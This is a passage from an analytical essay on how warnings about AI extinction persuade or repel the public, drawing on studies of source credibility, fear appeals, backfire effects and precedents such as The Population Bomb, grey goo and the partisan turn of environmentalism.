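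Credibility can also make people accept poor arguments. Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau that the usual sleeper effect arises when people focus on the arguments and treat the source as an afterthought. She and her colleagues studied people who focused on the source, and found that weak arguments from a credible communicator could become more persuasive over time. A famous author's success in persuading readers is therefore not evidence that the warning is correct.

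Recent health research is mixed on how much the source matters. *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing of health information* (Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues, 2026) combined 25 studies of health claims on social media and found that experts were only marginally more persuasive than non-experts. It made no difference whether the expert was a person, such as a doctor, or an organisation. *Communication Strategies to Promote COVID-19 Vaccination Intention*, a review of 61 studies, found that the source influenced people's intentions more consistently than the message's framing did, and that experts and general practitioners were especially important. The two reviews are compatible, since an effect can be consistent but small. People may also respond more to their own doctor than to a stranger with a medical degree on social media.

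The order in which people learn about a source could also matter. In *Should We Retire the Concept of Source Credibility?*, Andrews, Walter and Atad (2026) ran experiments with 474 and 411 people that varied whether participants learned a source's position before or after its qualifications. They concluded that the idea that credible sources communicate effectively needs qualification. The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states the book's position, so most people learn that first. If they find it absurd, they may judge the authors by it before learning anything about their careers.

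### Findings, policies and candidates

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Floyd Zhang studied how this affected the journal's reputation in *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19* (2023). In the summer of 2021 he randomly assigned about 4,260 Americans to read about either the endorsement or the journal's new visual design. He then asked how much they trusted *Nature* and scientists in general, and offered them articles about COVID-19.

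Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less than those who read about the design, and they trusted scientists in general somewhat less. They also requested *Nature*'s articles on vaccines more than a third less often. Biden supporters' trust rose only slightly, and most of the increases were too small to rule out chance. The endorsement barely changed anyone's view of either candidate. *Nature*'s editors replied that they would still endorse candidates when necessary. Their position is defensible in principle, but Zhang's results suggest that the journal lost readers by endorsing Biden and did not measurably help him.

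Research on scientists who support policies is more reassuring. For *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans one of six statements, chosen at random, from a fictional climate scientist. The statements ranged from a plain report of evidence to a call for a particular policy. The scientist's credibility was about equally high for five of them, including one that called for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations. It was lower only when he called for more nuclear power stations. None of the statements measurably changed trust in climate scientists as a group.

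In *Politicized Scientists* (2024), Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg examined Twitter posts by about 98,000 scientists between 2016 and 2022 and found that political comment was common. They then asked about 3,700 Americans and 135 journalists to rate invented academics whose posts differed in political leaning and strength. Politically neutral academics were the most credible. The stronger the political posts, the less people believed the academic and the less they wanted to read the academic's research, especially if they held opposing political views.

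Kotcher's results seem to conflict with the other two because the studies tested different acts. A scientist who reports that the planet is warming gives the audience evidence. One who calls for carbon limits adds a judgement about what to do, which many people accept as part of an expert's job. Someone who endorses a candidate or posts party slogans signals a party allegiance, and supporters of the other party can then treat everything that person says as coming from an opponent. The studies also measured different things. Kotcher asked people to rate a scientist, while Zhang found that people both turned down information and said they trusted it less.

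The exception in Kotcher's results, nuclear power, is a reason for caution. People expect a climate scientist to want carbon limits, but they may have seen his support for nuclear power as a personal preference or as outside his expertise. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal of a permanent ban on superintelligence, backed by military force, is also surprising, and diplomacy and arms control are not their field. The Spectator's reviewer complained that they often admit they are outside their expertise but still make confident recommendations. They might lose less credibility with a more modest policy or a co-author who knew about treaties.

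The advice to stay neutral is therefore broader than the evidence on advocacy supports. The evidence gives an author reason to avoid candidates and party disputes, but little reason to leave policy out of the book. However, if a policy becomes associated with one party, supporting it becomes a party cue even when the author has no allegiance.

### Messengers who speak against their own side

Listeners may learn more from a warning when its author was not already committed to giving it. If so, an author from the side that usually rejects the warning might be more persuasive than a non-partisan one.

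Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs tested this idea in *Correcting Misinformation About Climate Change* (2018). They showed Americans misleading claims about how far scientists agree on climate change, followed by corrections attributed to Republicans, Democrats or non-partisan scientists. The corrections from Republicans, who were speaking against their party's usual position, worked best, and they worked on Democrats and independents as well as Republicans. A Democrat such as Al Gore does not have this advantage. But the experiment concerned only what scientists think, and people can accept that scientists agree while still opposing climate policies. A gap between the parties also remained after the corrections.

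*Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change Through Targeted Advertising* (2021), a field experiment by Matthew Goldberg and colleagues, suggests that the approach can work outside the laboratory. The campaign ran online videos for a month in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers included a retired air force general, an evangelical climate scientist and Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman. The campaign increased Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, caused by people and harmful, with gains of several percentage points. Because the videos differed in content as well as in speaker, the experiment does not show how much of the effect came from who was speaking.

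Such messengers are scarce because people who speak out can lose their place in the group. Inglis lost his party's primary in 2010 after proposing a carbon tax, though conservative voters also disagreed with him on other issues. Such messengers also stop surprising people over time. When Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited AI researchers, began warning of catastrophe in 2023, he attracted attention because he had helped to create the technology. He now leads LawZero, a non-profit that works on making AI safe, and although his expertise is unchanged, his warnings no longer surprise anyone.

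Party membership may also matter less for AI than it did for climate change. A messenger is unexpected only if the audience expected them to take the other side, and on AI that expectation could come from their industry or profession. An engineer who leaves a well-paid job to warn about his employer's product is speaking against his interest, even if the audience doesn't know which party he supports.

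### Whom Americans say they trust on AI

The Future of Life Institute, the advocacy organisation that Tegmark leads, published a survey of 2,000 American adults that the research firm Bryson Gillette ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that people most trusted AI researchers at universities for guidance on AI safety. They also trusted international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists.

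One adult in five trusted nobody. That share was higher among people who had never used AI (35 per cent), those who said they knew nothing about it (31 per cent), Republican women (31 per cent) and conservatives (29 per cent). It was also 30 per cent among people very concerned about AI's long-term effects. Many of the people most open to a warning therefore distrust everyone who might give it, including academics, the most popular choice overall.

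Whom people trusted varied with how much they knew about AI. Bryson Gillette tested people's knowledge of current AI and divided them into three groups by score. Low scorers were as likely to choose AI company executives and engineers as researchers at universities and non-profits. High scorers favoured university researchers, though a quarter trusted no one. Suleyman's position at Microsoft might therefore reassure readers who know little about AI and put off those who know more.

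These answers show whom people say they trust, which is not the same as who persuades them. People may name university researchers because that seems the sensible answer, but get their information elsewhere. In the same survey, the leading sources of information about AI were social media, traditional news and science communicators. Respondents also chose from general categories, and a reader who trusts "AI researchers at universities" may still dislike a particular professor. In the Existential Risk Observatory's earlier tests, two articles from the same magazine had very different effects, a difference that trust in the magazine can hardly explain.

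In *Beyond the Facts*, Dioikitopoulos, Megalokonomou and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion directly, though for vaccines rather than AI. Young adults in Greece received the same message from either a medical scientist or a social media influencer, by conventional video or in virtual reality. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent experiment on AI risk. Researchers could attribute one page about superintelligence to a professor, a technology executive, a journalist, a retired general or a campaigner, and add party labels for some readers. For the results to be useful to a campaign, they would have to question participants again after a month and record who asked to read more.

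### Insiders, campaigners and journalists

Yudkowsky has studied the danger for longer than almost anyone, and even The Spectator's hostile review says he was among the first to take superintelligent AI seriously. He is self-taught and has no university degree, so he lacks the academic standing that Americans say they trust most. His long record does protect him from the accusation that talk of AI risk is advertising. The philosopher Huw Price answers that accusation in his endorsement of the book by pointing out that neither author comes from the AI industry, and that both were writing about the danger before the industry took its present form.

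The Spectator's review also shows how critics can use Yudkowsky's associations against him. It says his Harry Potter fan fiction inspired two notorious readers. One was Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda Research, the trading firm at the centre of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency collapse. The other was an activist known as "Ziz", whose followers face accusations over a series of violent deaths. The fan fiction makes Yudkowsky seem less expert, and the two readers make him seem less trustworthy. Neither bears on whether people could control a superintelligence, but newcomers to the subject have few other ways to judge him, and a source's credibility affects newcomers most. A failed forecast can also damage an author's standing.

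Suleyman's career in the industry makes him harder to dismiss as ignorant, but readers can interpret the same warnings in opposite ways. Some may believe him because he warns against his own products. Others may suspect that he wants to make his products sound powerful, or wants rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Geoffrey Hinton made such motives harder to suspect when he left Google in 2023 and said that he wanted to speak freely about the risks. An insider who leaves his job sends a stronger signal of honesty than one who stays, though he also gradually loses touch with what the companies are doing.

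An outside journalist such as Mallaby has no AI company or safety organisation to defend, and his book includes people who disagree with one another. But he depends on others for technical judgement. When two experts contradict each other, he has to decide whom to believe, and most readers can't tell whether he chose well. A writer who spends thirty hours with one founder may also come to see the field as that founder does. A journalist is probably best suited to showing the public that a serious argument exists, while defending it against specialists takes someone with deeper knowledge.

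Evidence from other fields suggests that the safest author for a general audience would be a university researcher with no party allegiance and no earlier career in warning about AI. Russell comes close, although he has warned about AI for years. Such an author's advantage over Yudkowsky or Suleyman could still be small, because the gaps between sources in the experiments shrank with time, and a better-written book by a less suitable author might easily make up the difference.

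### Endorsements as borrowed credibility

Authors who lack some part of credibility can try to borrow it from endorsers. The publisher's page for Yudkowsky and Soares's book carries about forty endorsements and quotations from reviews. Two of the endorsers, Ben Bernanke and Jack Shanahan, have had public careers at the top of established institutions, which Yudkowsky and Soares have not. Neither endorser brings expertise on superintelligence, since Bernanke is an economist and Shanahan ran military AI programmes rather than research into how such a system might behave. They can vouch only that a careful person with a reputation to lose read the book and did not think it foolish.

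The endorsers also differ in how much agreement they express with the book's argument. Jon Wolfsthal, who advised President Obama on nuclear security, writes that the book makes a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly wipe out humanity. Bernanke recommends it as a clear and compelling account of the risks but doesn't say how likely he thinks they are. Bengio calls it a thought-provoking scenario. Suzanne Spaulding, a former senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, says readers need not agree with its predictions or remedies. A reader who sees only their names could easily assume that all four accept the book's argument.

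Shanahan, who doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction, adds that his doubt may be a failure of imagination. Similarly, Bruce Schneier, a leading expert on computer security, wrote on his blog in 2023 that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction, but two years later he recommended the book to sceptics and believers alike. Such qualified praise may be easier to trust than Tegmark's, but it may still persuade less. Shanahan, for example, raises an objection without answering it. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review of research on persuasion found that messages of this kind tend to work slightly worse than one-sided ones, while messages that also answer the objection work better.

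Endorsers can bring party associations with them. The publisher's page includes endorsements from both Steve Bannon, who calls the book a landmark, and the actor Mark Ruffalo, well known for supporting left-wing causes. MIRI told its supporters that Soares also appeared on Bannon's podcast around the time of publication. The publisher can't ensure that people who hear about one endorsement also hear about the other, and a listener who hears only that Bannon likes the book receives a party cue.

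A line from Bernanke perhaps gives most readers a reason to pick the book up. It may be more useful to the worried but silent officials Soares describes, who could cite it when they raise the subject. Bernanke never said he agreed with the book, but that hardly matters for this purpose.

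## When a warning repels the people it is meant to persuade

Readers who distrust an author may ignore the warning. Some people who worry about AI fear a worse result, in which an alarming book makes sceptics more certain there is nothing to worry about. Most research on this kind of backfire concerns political facts, climate change and health.

### Corrections that seemed to harden people

The best-known evidence is Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In autumn 2005 they gave 130 American students a mock news report in which President Bush defended the Iraq war in words that might suggest Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some students read a version that also described an official inquiry that had found no stockpiles. All the students then said how far they agreed that Iraq had held such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before the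 invasion.

Among the 33 conservatives, 32 per cent of those who read the plain report agreed, compared with 64 per cent of those who also read the correction. Among everyone else, the correction lowered agreement from 22 to 13 per cent. Nyhan and Reifler called the rise among conservatives a *backfire effect*. They thought that people who argue hard against an unwelcome fact may think of so many reasons for their old view that they come to hold it more strongly.

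There were so few conservatives that the gap would have almost closed if three or four of them had answered differently. In spring 2006 Nyhan and Reifler tried a simpler version in a second study of 197 students, and this time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the weapons had existed. They did find another backfire among conservatives when they corrected the claim that tax cuts raise government revenue.

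In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) looked for the effect on a much larger scale. Poynter (2016) reported on an early draft in which they had corrected politicians' claims on 36 topics. Only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and it stopped when they simplified the wording. Their final study included five experiments with more than 10,100 people on 52 issues, and they concluded that none of their corrections could trigger a backfire.

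Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, agreed that the backfire effect is "extremely rare in practice". He now thinks corrections usually help a little, but the benefit fades or politicians undo it by repeating the false claim. When Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States. By 2012 that share had fallen back to its earlier level.

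These studies apply only partly to AI, because nobody can yet check a warning about superintelligence the way they could check whether Iraq had weapons. Even so, the studies give little reason to fear that hearing the argument will push ordinary sceptics further away. At Harvard, only 6 of the 89 people who answered both surveys were less worried afterwards. Nyhan's later work suggests a different danger, that readers will accept a book's case and then spend a year hearing politicians they trust dismiss it.

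Nyhan and Reifler's first experiment also bears on the claim by Trippenbach and colleagues that people reject messages that remind them of death. Before reading the news report, some of the students wrote about what would happen to them as they died, while the others wrote about watching television. Thinking about death did not significantly change what they believed about the weapons or how they responded to the correction. One small study on another subject can't settle whether the claim is right, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the mechanism applies to AI.

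### Frightening messages

Climate campaigners have worried about this for longer. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed that dire warnings threaten many people's cherished belief that the world is fair and orderly, and that some people protect this belief by doubting the warning. Their first experiment used 97 Berkeley undergraduates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. The students read an article about the dangers of global warming that ended either with catastrophe or with ways to solve the problem. Among those who believed strongly in a just world, the bleak ending increased scepticism and the hopeful one reduced it.

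Kaplan's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the second experiment, which had 45 participants. The researchers nudged half of them towards believing in a just world by having them unscramble sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail". The other half unscrambled sentences with the opposite message. Both groups then watched two campaign videos, one of which showed a train speeding towards a small girl. People in the first group were 29 per cent more sceptical about climate change than those in the second, and 21 per cent less willing to reduce their own emissions. Because both groups watched the same videos, the experiment can't show that a gentler film would have worked better.

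For years people cited these results as proof that gloomy warnings backfire. Then Willer, Abeles and colleagues, including Feinberg, wrote in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021) that the original experiments had too few participants to be reliable, and proposed repeating them with 6,860 people.

A much larger study found that alarm has mixed effects. Nearly 250 researchers tested climate messages on 59,000 people in 63 countries, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). Messages about dire consequences raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12 per cent, more than any other messages did. But two of the researchers, quoted by the website Resilience, warn that the same messages can leave people feeling helpless and less inclined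 to act. An author writing about AI might accept that trade-off, because a book's effect on the country depends heavily on readers passing its message on.

Keith Gaby of the Environmental Defense Fund, which made the videos, gave Kaplan a similar defence. He said that strong messages help to stir people who already agree, and that one of the fund's current advertisements was aimed at Congress rather than the public.

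### Why a remedy matters

A *fear appeal* is health researchers' term for a message that tries to frighten people into protecting themselves. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour about 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, compared with milder messages or none. The researchers found no circumstances in which such messages reliably backfired. The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people they could do something about the threat.

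*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* summarises a widely used theory that could explain why some warnings repel people. According to the theory, people who hear a warning first judge how serious the threat is and whether it could affect them. If it seems serious, they then consider whether anything would help and whether they could do it. A parent who learns that measles is dangerous and that the clinic offers a vaccine can deal with the danger by making an appointment. A parent who can't get the vaccine can only deal with the fear, perhaps by deciding that the risk is exaggerated or by changing the subject.

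This theory poses a problem for books on superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international ban, which no reader can enact alone. Readers can write to a legislator or go to a protest, but many will doubt that it would make any difference. A senator has more power over the outcome, and so less reason to ignore the warning. The health studies mostly concern steps people can take to protect themselves, so fear is probably less useful than those studies suggest when only governments can remove the danger.

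Tannenbaum also found that fear appeals work better when they ask for something people do once, like getting vaccinated, than for a habit they must keep up, as *Misinformation lingers in memory* notes. This is somewhat encouraging for authors who want readers to call a congressional office, because a call is more like a one-time act than a habit.

Researchers still disagree about how effective fear is. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who think it works only in very rare cases and otherwise makes people defensive. In an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, pictures of children with the diseases that vaccines prevent strengthened some parents' false belief that vaccines cause autism. Much of the research also measures only what people say. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear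 generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies recorded whether people got vaccinated, and it found that fear made no difference.

### Tests of messages about AI

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote eighteen messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered fifteen questions. For each question, they saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and the least compelling. A message scored well if people picked it as the most compelling much more often than as the least. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

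The researchers conclude that extinction is an ineffective theme, but they tested only which messages people preferred to others. If all eighteen had made people want to act, one theme would still have come last. The researchers did not compare people who had seen a message with people who had seen none, or count how many signed a petition or contacted a politician. A campaigner with room for one slogan can still use the ranking, which shows that most Americans find jobs more compelling than extinction.

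The result also varied more than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract puts existential risk last in every demographic group, but the paper reports that it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second-worst in some other groups. A single message could also shift a theme's score a lot. Mental health did badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, people picked the theme's messages as best about as often as worst.

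People in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely saw the issue as a reason for political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. The three organisations behind the paper promote the strategy that its test supported, and the paper names no outside funder.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to a script on AI risk. In the first round, in late July 2026, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of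 the incident, and many were horrified. Conservatives now also found catastrophic risk plausible.

Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, replacing a claim that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising, and admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. So the incident can't be credited with the whole effect, though it is the most likely explanation. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or who paid. An organisation that wants tighter regulation probably did, since the stated aim was to find a convincing case for safety rules.

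If the result holds up, it helps explain why warnings about extinction did badly in October 2025, when campaigners had no comparable story to tell. It also suggests that the most useful thing a new book could contain is a clear account of something that has already happened. Yudkowsky and Soares published too early to include the Hugging Face break-in.

In the first round, participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. This supports the case for leaving extinction out of campaigns, at least for measures like these. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be much harder to justify to someone who doesn't think it could kill people. However, most of the conservative men who worried that China would ignore rules that bound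 the United States supported a binding international agreement.

### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Another complaint is that warnings of extinction frighten people about the wrong thing. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* urged people, in the headline of an editorial, to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday while AI posed risks today. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, asked why people should not care about both. As his title implies, he thinks a big enough possible disaster deserves serious attention even if its probability is low.

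Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from present harms in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described harms it already causes, or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms such as bias. All groups worried much more about the present harms. The study is the largest of the AI tests. It is also the most independent, because both researchers work at the University of Zurich and the money was probably public, as Gilardi held a grant from the European Research Council.

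For individual readers, worry about superintelligence does not seem to displace worry about AI's present harms, at least in the short term. Institutions may behave differently, because a day that a committee spends on superintelligence is not available for software that decides who gets bail. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

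*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) takes apart one version of the institutional argument. It runs as follows:

1. Talk of extinction makes AI seem immensely powerful.
2. This attracts hype and investment.
3. The hype draws attention away from the harm AI does now.

The second step may be wrong about cause and effect, since ChatGPT's success could have produced both the investment and the fear. The third step doesn't necessarily follow either. People might examine a product more closely because everyone is talking about it. The paper does allow that technology executives who resist regulation while promising to police themselves could distract from present harms.

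### The Population Bomb

A book that persuades its readers can still damage its cause later if its forecasts fail. The usual example is *The Population Bomb* (1968), which the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote with his wife Anne. It opened by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Sales rose sharply after Ehrlich appeared on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show* in 1970, and the book eventually sold more than two million copies.

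Famines did occur in the 1970s, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia among other places, but they killed perhaps a few million people. Ehrlich also wrote that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. India's population grew by more than 150 million in that time without the collapse he expected. The world now has more than twice as many people as in 1968 and produces more food per person.

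In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted and chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper they bought $200 worth of each. If the total price, after allowing for inflation, was higher ten years later, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it was lower, they would pay him. Over the decade the world gained more than 800 million people, yet the price of all five metals fell. Together the metals lost more than half their value, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for the difference, $576.07.

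Simon was partly lucky, because metal prices were unusually high in 1980. Economists who later reran the bet for other ten-year periods since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The price of tungsten is also a poor measure of famine. But the bet gave Ehrlich's critics a brief story with a winner and an exact sum, and people who reject other environmental warnings still tell it.

Ehrlich's defenders reply that a warning can prompt the action that proves it wrong. This happened, at least partly, in the late 1990s, when programmers warned that computers that stored the year as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, very little failed, and many people decided that the warning had been a false alarm. But the repairs don't fully explain why so little failed, because countries that had prepared much less,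 such as Italy, also had few problems.

The defence is weaker for *The Population Bomb*. The spread of high-yielding wheat and rice was the main reason the famines did not come, and Norman Borlaug had begun breeding the wheat in Mexico in the 1940s. India imported 18,000 tonnes of the new seed in 1966, two years before the book came out. Earlier fears about population did help by encouraging the foundations that paid for this research, but Ehrlich's book came too late to be responsible.

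Some of the action he called for was harmful. He wrote that the United States should have helped India carry out a proposal for compulsory sterilisation of men with three or more children. In a single year, 1976 to 1977, the Indian government sterilised about eight million people, many of them under pressure or by force. India's leaders had their own reasons, and foreign lenders had been pressing them to slow population growth. The book was at most a small part of the cause, but it did help make such measures seem respectable. Critics are likely to recall this when an author demands emergency powers over AI.

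Ehrlich kept his standing with scientists. In 1990, the year he paid Simon, he won both a MacArthur fellowship and the Crafoord Prize, one of the highest honours in ecology. The damage was greater for people who issued later warnings and had to explain why theirs were different.

Yudkowsky and Soares are less exposed to a failed prediction than Ehrlich was, because their title makes a conditional claim and gives no date. If nobody has built a superintelligence by 2040, they will not have been wrong. But this also lets sceptics complain that no ordinary event would count against them. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues took a greater risk by putting a year in the title of *AI 2027*, a scenario they published in April 2025. Many people will judge the scenario by that year, even though its writers never claimed to be certain.

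### Grey goo

Specialists may also disown a warning about their field. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He thought they could bring enormous benefits, but warned that copies that escaped control might spread and consume every living thing, an outcome he called "gray goo".

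For years, few people besides enthusiasts paid attention to the idea. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, wrote an essay in *Wired* that cited self-replicating machines as a reason to give up some research altogether. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) was about a swarm of tiny predatory robots that hunts its heroes. By then the US government was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on nanotechnology, mostly on new materials and tiny electronic parts that could not copy themselves.

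Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, became Drexler's chief opponent. He argued that no mechanical hand could place atoms one by one, because its own atoms would get in the way and stick to whatever it held. In an exchange of letters published in December 2003, he wrote that Drexler and the people around him had "scared our children". That same month President Bush signed a law that authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. Very little of the money went to the machines Drexler had in mind.

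In 2004 Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". He and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that factories could make things from molecules without any machine that copied itself in the wild, so nobody would have a reason to build such a machine. By then other scientists had largely defined nanotechnology without him.

Scientists opposed Drexler only partly because they feared the public's reaction. Smalley had a serious objection from chemistry, and many scientists would have doubted Drexler's machines even if he had never mentioned a danger. Researchers also stood to lose a great deal of funding if voters came to associate their work with the end of the world. The episode shows how quickly scientists can turn on someone whose warning threatens their funding when they already think he is wrong about the science.

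AI researchers have the same financial motive, but they have not united against the warning. Eminent scientists such as Hinton and Bengio have endorsed it, and the heads of the leading companies say the danger is real. Drexler had no comparable allies among chemists. A book that linked AI risk to a vivid scenario specialists thought impossible could still give sceptical researchers an easy target, even if the general argument did not depend on that scenario.

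### Violence

The most serious objection to extreme warnings is that they will lead someone to violence. Early on 10 April 2026, an attacker threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. According to Transformer, police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. They reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within two days police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected with him, over shots fired at the house, then released them while the investigation continued.

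The suspect had written online about extinction from AI, and had reportedly posted 34 messages over a couple of years on PauseAI's public chat server, under a name taken from the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. If he did carry out the attack, fear of AI was probably among his motives. The link to any book is much weaker. Transformer echoes Yudkowsky and Soares's title when it describes what such a man might believe, but it doesn't report that he had read their book, and he had probably become interested in the subject before the book came out. Transformer's article also appeared within weeks of the arrest, before a trial could test the evidence about what he did or why.

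Warnings may encourage such attacks because someone who is certain that a few companies are about to kill everyone may conclude that it is right to hurt a few people to stop them. Almost nobody who believes the companies are that dangerous will attack anyone, but a bestseller reaches many people, and one attacker is enough to do harm. Careless language, like the Baltimore video producer's remark about burning down the laboratories, adds to the risk. Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes as a way for governments to enforce a treaty, but an angry reader may not distinguish that from private violence.

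Transformer offers the climate movement as a counterexample. Campaigners have told the public for decades that global warming threatens civilisation, yet oil executives have not faced the violence one might expect if such messages reliably made people dangerous. This suggests that such violence is rare, though radical environmentalists have committed arson, including a fire that destroyed buildings at a Colorado ski resort in 1998. Climate change is also gradual, whereas someone who expects superintelligence within a few years may feel there is no time for elections and lawsuits.

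Many of the people who cheered the attack online seem to have had reasons other than fear of extinction. Transformer compares their jokes to the admiration for Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accused of murdering the head of an American health insurer in December 2024. Anger at rich executives was enough to make him a hero to some. A campaign about lost jobs could feed the same anger without mentioning superintelligence.

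PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence and intimidation. Transformer suggests that organised politics could make attacks less likely by giving frightened people something else to do. This fits research on fear, which finds that people respond better when they can see a useful step to take, but nobody has tested the idea on people already considering violence. An author can at least say plainly that attacks are wrong and would make a treaty harder to win, and tell readers what they can lawfully do instead.

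## How earlier causes became partisan

A warning can persuade its readers and still fail if one party adopts it and the other turns against it. Around 1970, America's two parties competed to pass laws against pollution. By the 2010s, few subjects divided their supporters more than the environment.

Some people blame the change on the messenger, usually Al Gore. Others point out that climate policy threatened coal and oil companies, which had the money to organise against it. Political scientists often stress the cues that party leaders send. Environmentalists may also have chosen their allies badly. An author can decide how to present a cause and whom to appear with, but can't control what a policy costs or what party leaders say about it. A non-partisan book is therefore much more likely to keep AI out of party politics if messengers and alliances are what make a cause partisan.

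### From agreement to division

Senator Gaylord Nelson, a Democrat, proposed the first Earth Day and recruited a Republican congressman, Pete McCloskey, to co-chair it. An estimated 20 million people took part on 22 April 1970. Only one member of Congress voted against the Clean Air Act later that year. President Nixon, a Republican, signed it, partly because he expected to face its main author, Senator Edmund Muskie, in the 1972 election. When Nixon vetoed a water pollution bill in 1972 because of its cost, large majorities of both parties overrode him.

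The agreement was never complete. Republicans in Congress were already somewhat more likely than Democrats to vote against environmental bills, and some of Reagan's first appointees tried to weaken the agencies they ran. But Reagan's administration also helped set up the UN panel that assesses climate science. In 1990 his successor, George H. W. Bush, signed a law that made power stations cut the emissions that cause acid rain. In 1992 the Senate approved the UN's first climate treaty without recording how each senator voted.

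Voters divided later than politicians did. In 1998 Gallup found that just under half of each party's supporters thought the effects of global warming had already begun. Ten years later about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula report in the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization* that the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worried a great deal about climate change grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017.

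### Allies and bad bills

In *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, a 2024 report for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger points out that environmentalism was popular before it was partisan, and that the partisan divide is much wider in the United States than in most other rich democracies. Conservatives' dislike of regulation therefore can't explain the divide alone. In *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of the report, he attributes the divide to choices that particular people made.

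In his account, environmentalists allied with Democrats before the fossil fuel industry allied with Republicans. As a student, Gore had taken classes from Roger Revelle, one of the first scientists to investigate global warming. In the 1980s he led congressional hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. Scientists and environmentalists worked closely with him and never looked as hard for a Republican equivalent. When Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate in 1992, the two won the endorsement of groups such as the Sierra Club, which had mostly stayed out of party politics.

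Two defeats followed. In 1993 Clinton proposed a tax on energy that also covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit almost no carbon dioxide. Each exemption he gave one industry encouraged others to ask for their own, and he settled for a small tax on petrol. Some Democrats who had voted for the energy tax lost their seats in 1994, when Republicans won the House for the first time in forty years. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones. That December Gore flew to Japan to rescue negotiations on the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty of that kind. Clinton's government signed it, but Clinton never asked the Senate to ratify it.

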